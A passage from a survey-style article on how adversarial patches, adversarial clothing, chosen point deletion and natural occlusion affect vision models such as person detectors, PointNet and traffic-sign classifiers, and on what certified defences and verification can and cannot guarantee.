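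How well a defence works can depend on whether the attacker knows about it. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two people turning around in patterned shirts and trousers. Clothes designed for the undefended Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from it in 96% of frames, but from a version trained on pixel-level attacks in only 5%. New clothes designed for the trained version raised the success rate against it to 77%. A single set designed for three versions of the detector succeeded at least 65% of the time against each of nine defences.

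Two wearers are too few to measure the danger precisely, but a rise from 5% to 77% is hard to attribute to chance. Pixel-level training seems to stop people who buy or copy a pattern made for an ordinary detector, but it protects much less against someone who can obtain the defended model and design a pattern for it.

Larger patches also weakened a defence tested by Zhang and colleagues, which limits unusually strong signals inside the detector. The defence clearly protected against an adapted patch of the usual size, but gave almost no protection when the patch was one and a half times as wide.

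There is much less evidence on face recognition. *RADAP* (2023) proposes a defence against various kinds of patches on faces, but no public benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to test such defences as broadly as Zheng and colleagues did for person detection. Certification is also harder for faces. A method that blanks out parts of the image would have to recognise a person with any two squares missing, including one over each eye, and distinguish that person from strangers not in its database.

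### Does training on patches help with natural occlusion?

A defence against patches would be much more useful if it also handled occlusion by parked cars and ordinary masks. Wu et al. and Li et al. did not test their models on naturally occluded people, so the evidence on whether such defences help there is indirect.

Training against the rectangular attack may help somewhat, because the attack first finds where a plain grey rectangle does the most harm, so the model trains on faces with important features covered. In the published examples, the rectangles cover the eyes or the upper lip, and Wu and colleagues note that this also makes the faces harder for people to recognise.

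*PatchCleanser* connects the two problems more directly, because it certifies an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every pair of blank masks, which are plain occluders. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), the method trains its classifier with Cutout, which removes randomly placed squares from the training images. Training on images with missing parts thus supports a defence against patches, but this doesn't show that training on patches prepares a model well for occlusion.

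One reason to doubt that these defences stop occlusion attacks is that occlusion can hide much more than the training rectangles did. Those rectangles covered about 10% of each face, while the largest masks in NIST's tests hid around 70%, and heavy occlusion in the Caltech dataset starts at 35% of the body. Training with larger patches may not help. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of their training patches, average precision against the printed square fell from 78.3% to 63.4%. They suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the model to learn from.

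Their patches also differ from real occluders in that much of the body remains visible through them, because they can change each pixel value by at most 64 steps. A detector trained on them may learn to ignore misleading patterns without learning to recognise a pedestrian from the head and shoulders.

Defences that erase suspicious regions could even make naturally occluded people harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues dressed simulated people in random patterns that were not designed to fool a detector. SAC, a defence that finds and removes suspected patches, reduced average precision from 88.5% to 48.5%. If only a pedestrian's patterned jacket is visible above a car, such a defence might erase the only part of the person that the detector could have used.

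*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) criticises defences for treating patches and natural noise as separate problems, and research on occlusion has the same split. On present evidence, training on patches may well help with small occluders, such as a hand over the mouth or a sticker on a sign, but there is little reason to expect it to help much when a parked car hides a child's legs and chest.

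## Does surviving random or natural occlusion show that a model is safe from chosen occlusion?

Testing with random occlusion shows how typical losses of information affect a model. An attacker looks for the most damaging loss, which a random test is unlikely to include. Wicker and Kwiatkowska measured the difference on networks that classify 3D data. One network still recognised 79.4% of objects after losing a random quarter of each object's points, but only 17.9% when an algorithm chose which points to remove.

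They justify the study with research on ordinary images. They write that researchers had studied occlusion in pedestrian and face recognition, and that safety tests should include it because pedestrians and vehicles are not always fully visible. The two works they cite, by Mathias and colleagues and by Noh and colleagues, both concern pedestrian detection, so they give no source for the claim about faces.

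### How a few points can decide the label

Wicker and Kwiatkowska attacked two kinds of network. VoxNet divides space into a grid of small cubes and uses the probability that something occupies each cube. PointNet takes a point cloud directly and converts each point into a list of 1,024 numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps only the largest number across all points, a step called max pooling. A further network then classifies the object from these largest numbers.

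As a result, many points have no influence on the answer. In an invented example with two-number lists, point A produces (0.9, 0.1), point B produces (0.4, 0.7) and point C produces (0.3, 0.6). The pooled list is (0.9, 0.7). The critical set contains every point whose removal would change the pooled list, which here means A and B but not C. If B is removed, the second number drops to 0.6 and C becomes critical.

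For objects with 2,048 points, PointNet's critical set typically contained 450 to 500 points, about a quarter of the total. PointNet's designers presented the critical set as a source of robustness, since most points can go missing without any effect. Wicker and Kwiatkowska argued that an attacker can also use the set to choose which points to remove. In VoxNet, every occupied cube has some influence, so they treated the most influential 25% as critical.

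They define an occlusion of a point cloud x as any subset x′ of its points, and look for the smallest removal that changes the label N:

minimise |x| − |x′|, subject to x′ ⊆ x and N(x′) ≠ N(x)

Here |x| is the number of points. A cloud of n points has 2ⁿ − 1 possible occlusions, far too many to try, so their algorithm, Iterative Salience Occlusion, narrows the search to critical points.

1. The software computes the critical set and ranks its points by their influence on the network.
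2. It goes down the ranking and removes each point unless that would raise the network's confidence in the correct label. It stops when the label changes.
3. If the label is still correct at the end of the ranking, the software computes a new critical set from the remaining points and continues.
4. Once the label is wrong, it tries to put back each removed point and keeps it in the cloud if the label stays wrong. This discards unnecessary removals.
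5. It can start again with a different ranking, until it meets a stopping condition such as a time limit.

An attacker without access to PointNet's internals can find the critical points by removing one point at a time and checking whether the output changes. In tests on lidar data, this black-box attack lowered accuracy as much as the white-box attack, but took about 24 seconds per object instead of 5.

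### Random and chosen removal on the same networks

Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained both networks on ModelNet10 and ModelNet40, which contain 3D computer models in 10 and 40 categories, and on objects from KITTI's lidar recordings. They tested each network on 200 objects. For comparison, they also removed each object's points in one random order until the label changed. The table shows accuracy after each kind of removal.

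| Network and data | Nothing removed | 25% at random | 25% chosen | 50% at random | 50% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet10 | 86.1% | 84.0% | 27% | 83.0% | 5% |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 17.9% | 78.2% | 4.1% |
| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0% | 72.5% | 49.5% | 72.0% | 37.5% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet10 | 79.8% | 72.1% | 1.0% | 66.9% | 0% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1% | 60.9% | 0% | 39.1% | 0% |
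| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5% | 55.5% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |

VoxNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell to 0% after it lost 6.5% of its input. In one published example, PointNet labelled a man in a winter coat and beanie as a plant after the algorithm removed 32 of his 2,048 points. There are about 10⁷⁰ ways to pick 32 points out of 2,048, so removing points in a single random order has practically no chance of producing any particular set.

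PointNet lost less accuracy than VoxNet under random removal on all three datasets, and also when the algorithm chose a quarter of the points to remove. A random test can therefore help compare two networks, even if it greatly overstates how safe they are.

The paper also says that removing a chosen half of the data brought every model below 10%, but its table shows PointNet at 37.5% on KITTI. The KITTI task has only three classes, which may make a label harder to change, but that can't be the whole explanation because VoxNet fell to 0% on the same task.

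### Why neither test resembles a parked car

Randomly removing points thins an object out evenly, whereas a parked car hides one connected part of it. Suppose a network recognises cars by their wing mirrors, and a mirror is represented by ten points. Removing a random quarter of all points removes all ten with a probability of about 0.25¹⁰, or one in a million, and removing three quarters does so only about 6% of the time. Some of the mirror's points therefore almost always remain after random removal, but a lamp post in front of the mirror hides all ten.

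PointNet's accuracy could therefore easily fall below its 79.4% on ModelNet40 when something ordinary hides a quarter of an object. Wicker and Kwiatkowska did not test a connected occluder, so their results don't show how far below.

The chosen removals have the opposite problem, because no solid object could produce them. The algorithm can delete one point on a man's shoulder, another on his knee and a third on his hat while keeping everything in between. The attacker would need access to the sensor's data to do this, just as no sticker could cover thousands of scattered pixels.

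The search covers every possible subset of points, including any that a real occluder could hide. If removing up to 25% of the points can never change the label, then a van that hides no more than that can't change it either. But a successful scattered removal does not show that a van would also succeed. The low figures in the table show that these networks lack a strong form of robustness, but they are poor predictions of how the networks would perform on objects behind parked cars.

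Wicker and Kwiatkowska also describe their algorithm as a verification method, because it is supposed to find the smallest harmful removal if given enough time. This would require trying every order of the critical points. For 450 points, the number of orders has about 1,000 digits, but the tests allowed only two seconds per object on ModelNet10 and five on ModelNet40. Removing 6.5% was therefore enough to defeat VoxNet, but removing less might also work.

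Even with unlimited time, the algorithm might miss a solution, because step 2 keeps any point whose removal would raise the network's confidence. If removing two points together would change the label, but removing either one alone would raise the confidence, the algorithm may keep both. This weakens the guarantee, but the evidence of vulnerability still holds because every wrong label the algorithm found is a real error.

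The KITTI results also have limited relevance to pedestrians. The networks had to sort objects into cars, trucks and everything else. Human annotators had already marked where each object was, whereas a pedestrian detector has to find the person first. The researchers also selected objects with enough points to be easy to recognise, but distant people may return few points even when nothing hides them.

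### Other attacks that delete points

*PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018) had reported a similar gap, using a faster way to estimate each point's influence. On ModelNet40, PointNet was 87.7% accurate after losing 200 of 1,024 points at random, but only 44.3% accurate after losing the 200 most influential ones. Since both methods found a gap, it is unlikely to be specific to one algorithm. *Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that another attack selected points almost identical to PointNet's critical set, which supports Wicker and Kwiatkowska's explanation.

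According to the 2018 paper, removing the 5% most influential points can sometimes fool a person too. In those cases the network's new answer may be reasonable, because the remaining points look like something else. The same could be true of the larger removals in the table above, so an accuracy of 0% after an algorithm removes half of an object doesn't show that a better network would have recognised what was left.

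*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a survey, describes versions of this attack that remove 100 or 200 points as popular. A variant moves the influential points towards the centre of the cloud instead of deleting them, which changes the shape in a similar way. This variant resembles occlusion even less, because an occluder hides points without moving them.

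Some defences remove points before the network classifies the object, for example at random or because they lie far from the rest. This makes sense against an attacker who has added or moved points, but there is little reason to expect it to help when points are missing.

### The same square at the edge and in the middle

Images allow a fairer comparison, because a tester can move a single solid cover across the picture and see where it causes the most errors. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) placed a black square at 36 positions on photos of German traffic signs, covering about 8% of the image each time. The square caused a small neural network to misread about 3% of the signs when placed near the border and 50 to 59% when placed in the four central positions.

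A tester who picked one of the 36 positions at random would have a one in nine chance of choosing a central one. An attacker would choose the centre every time, and wouldn't need to know anything about the network, because anyone can see that the digits are there. With the digits covered, signs for 30, 50 and 80 km/h look the same, so many of these errors come from missing information.

Saxena and colleagues also measured the worst case with up to two squares. PatchCleanser, a defence they wanted to use, covers an image with pairs of blanks and certifies it only if the model classifies it correctly every time. The certified share of images is therefore the model's accuracy when an attacker may place one or two plain squares anywhere on the grid. The small network classified 97.9% of uncovered signs correctly, but its certified share was 1.7%. ResNet-50, a much larger network, classified 99.2%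 correctly, and its certified share was 4.8%.

They then trained both networks on images covered by random pairs of these squares, with extra weight on positions near the centre. This raised the certified share to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. Much of the weakness was therefore avoidable, and accuracy on uncovered signs fell by only about one percentage point.

The trained networks were also tested on patches with optimised patterns, which covered less than a third of the area of one black square. The table shows their accuracy under this attack, and the last column shows it when the software also runs PatchCleanser's checks with blanks before answering.

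| Network | Training | Plain squares, worst places | Patch, no defence | Patch, with PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network | On covered images | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | On covered images | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

The small network became much better at coping with plain squares but, without another defence, slightly worse at coping with patches. ResNet-50 improved against both. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once, so another run might give different results for the patches. Even so, surviving a plain cover in the worst place does not by itself make a model safe from a smaller printed pattern. It does make PatchCleanser work, because the software can cover the patch and still recognise the sign.

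The patches were digital, and the attack placed each one at a random position without accounting for PatchCleanser. An attacker who also chose the position could probably do more damage, but the certified shares would still hold for one patch of the assumed size.

### Grey covers, leaves and rubble

A grey or black square is a convenient substitute for a natural occluder, but it may be too easy a test. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) checked this in *OASIC* with photos of 196 kinds of car. They used DINOv2, a large transformer, which is a network that divides an image into tiles and can relate each tile to all the others. The researchers covered irregular areas of each car, up to 90% of the image, with either plain grey or cut-outs of foliage, smoke or rubble.

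For a model trained only on unobstructed cars, foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than grey covers did, and smoke was less harmful than either. Maps of the image areas that most influenced the model suggest why. With grey covers, the model still relied on the visible parts of the car, but with foliage and rubble, the occluder itself often influenced the model.

Gijzen and colleagues detected the occluder and painted it grey before classification. They also trained a separate model for each level of occlusion and chose among them based on how much of the image seemed to be covered. No single model was best at every level, so a good result with 20% of an object hidden doesn't guarantee a good result with 70% hidden.

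*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Its model estimates which way an object is facing, and an estimate counts as correct if it is within 30 degrees. The model was right 63.0% of the time with realistic occluders over 60 to 80% of the object, but only 44.0% of the time with a black rectangle over 70% of the object's bounding box.

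However, the percentages measure different things. A box also contains background, so a rectangle that fills 70% of it may hide more than 70% of the object. The model had also trained on images with random patches over them, so it is unclear which kind of occluder is harder for this model when both hide the same amount of the object.

Accuracy can also collapse quickly as occlusion increases. In Fischer and colleagues' results, it fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% as the rectangle grew to cover 40% of the box, and was still 70.8% at 50%, but it was just 20.4% at 80%. Someone who tested only up to 40% could have concluded that occlusion hardly matters.

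Occlusion can also change which model performs best. Without occlusion, Fischer and colleagues' model beat Orient Anything V2, a competing model, by 79.8% to 76.5%. With 60 to 80% of the object covered, it trailed by 63.0% to 70.6%. The models differ in training data and image resolution, so these results don't show which design is better.

*Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) concluded that handling a uniform mask does not imply robustness to real-world occlusion. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw and Luzi, 2024) introduced a benchmark with both real and artificial occlusion, partly because researchers had rarely compared methods with one another.

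### Are transformers safer?

When parts of an image are missing, transformers tend to stay more accurate than convolutional networks, an older type that builds its answer from small neighbouring areas. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) removed tiles from images at random, from the most important regions, or from the least important ones. Transformers kept more of their accuracy than ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Removing the important tiles is closer to an attack than removing random ones, but it doesn't involve searching for the combination that would make a particular network fail.

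*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found a similar advantage for transformer versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Transformer and convolutional versions did about equally well on unobstructed vehicles, but the transformers did much better when many small occluders, such as the bars of a grid or drops of rain, covered the picture. Of two models with the same design, the one trained on more varied images was more robust.

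We can infer little about adversarial patches from these results. In Li and colleagues' tests, a printed square hid people from DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, more effectively than from the two convolutional detectors. One model is too few to judge transformer-based detectors in general, but this result shows that using a transformer doesn't by itself protect a detector.

None of these studies tested all three of random covers, realistic occluders and a search for the worst position on the same model. The effect sizes come from different models and tasks, so a developer can't use them to calculate how much lower a model's accuracy would be against an attacker than in a random test.

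### What a proof can cover

Failing to find a harmful occluder is weaker evidence than proving that none exists. For a single-colour occluder, a tester can prove this by trying every position and colour. A 5 by 5 pixel square has 576 possible positions on a 28 by 28 pixel image, so with 256 shades of grey there are 147,456 cases to run.

A free pattern has far too many combinations to try. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) showed that the difference between the two problems is fundamental for binarized networks, in which each neuron outputs −1 or +1 depending on the sign of its input.

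With a cover of one colour c in a fixed place, the input to a neuron in the first layer is

m × c + q

where m and q are constants. As c increases, the sign of this sum can change only once. If the first layer has 100 neurons, there are at most 100 colours at which anything changes, and between them the network's answer stays the same. The tester needs to try at most 101 colours for each position, or 58,176 cases in the example, even if the colour can be any real number. With a free pattern, the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

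Ordinary networks are harder to check. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *OccRob* that the problem is NP-complete for them, even when the cover has a single colour. Their version also allows covers that don't line up with whole pixels, so trying every whole-pixel position is not enough. Their tool adds a few layers in front of the network to turn the cover's position, size and colour into an altered image. A solver then either proves that no such cover changes the combined network's answer or returns one that does.

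Guo and colleagues tested networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, simple units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. In one test on a handwritten-digit network with 600 ReLUs, the pixels in a 2 by 2 square could change by up to 5% of the brightness range. The tool proved that 28 of 30 digits were safe. With a 5 by 5 square and changes of up to 40%, it proved only 8 of the 30 safe. Successful proofs took about two minutes on average in the easier setting and almost six in the harder one. Because the change to each pixel is limited, much of the digit can remain visible through the square, unlike with an opaque sticker.

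Nakagawa and colleagues' method is faster, but the 91% success rate reported earlier covers an even narrower attack. The attacker can alter one group of four pixels by a total l2 norm of 0.1, or about 13 steps out of 255 if all four change equally. Each proof also rules out only one wrong digit. The 91% rate came from a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. On a network with three layers of 100, the best rate for an adversarially trained model was 69%. Nakagawa and colleagues leave high-resolution images and modern networks to future work.

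Methods based on blanks work on much larger networks because they run the model many times instead of analysing its inner workings. *CertMask* reports certifying 75.5% of ImageNet photos against patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser with the same type of transformer. CertMask places the blanks so that exactly six of them hide the whole patch, and returns the label that appears exactly six times.

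This rule seems able to fail when a seventh blank hides enough of the patch for the model to give the right answer. The correct label then appears seven times, and the software falls back on the majority answer, which may be the attacker's. The 75.5% may therefore not be guaranteed.

A few researchers have applied the same verification method to local and global changes. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) did so for a network that locates chosen points on an object, and verification succeeded about as often for local occlusions as for changes in brightness and contrast. But this result is for changes of moderate strength, and a change in brightness affects the whole image in a simple way, unlike a computed pixel-level attack.

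Like PatchCleanser's certificates, all of these proofs hold only for covers of a stated size. Each proof also applies to only one image, so a certificate for a photo of one pedestrian would not show that the detector can find another pedestrian behind the same square.
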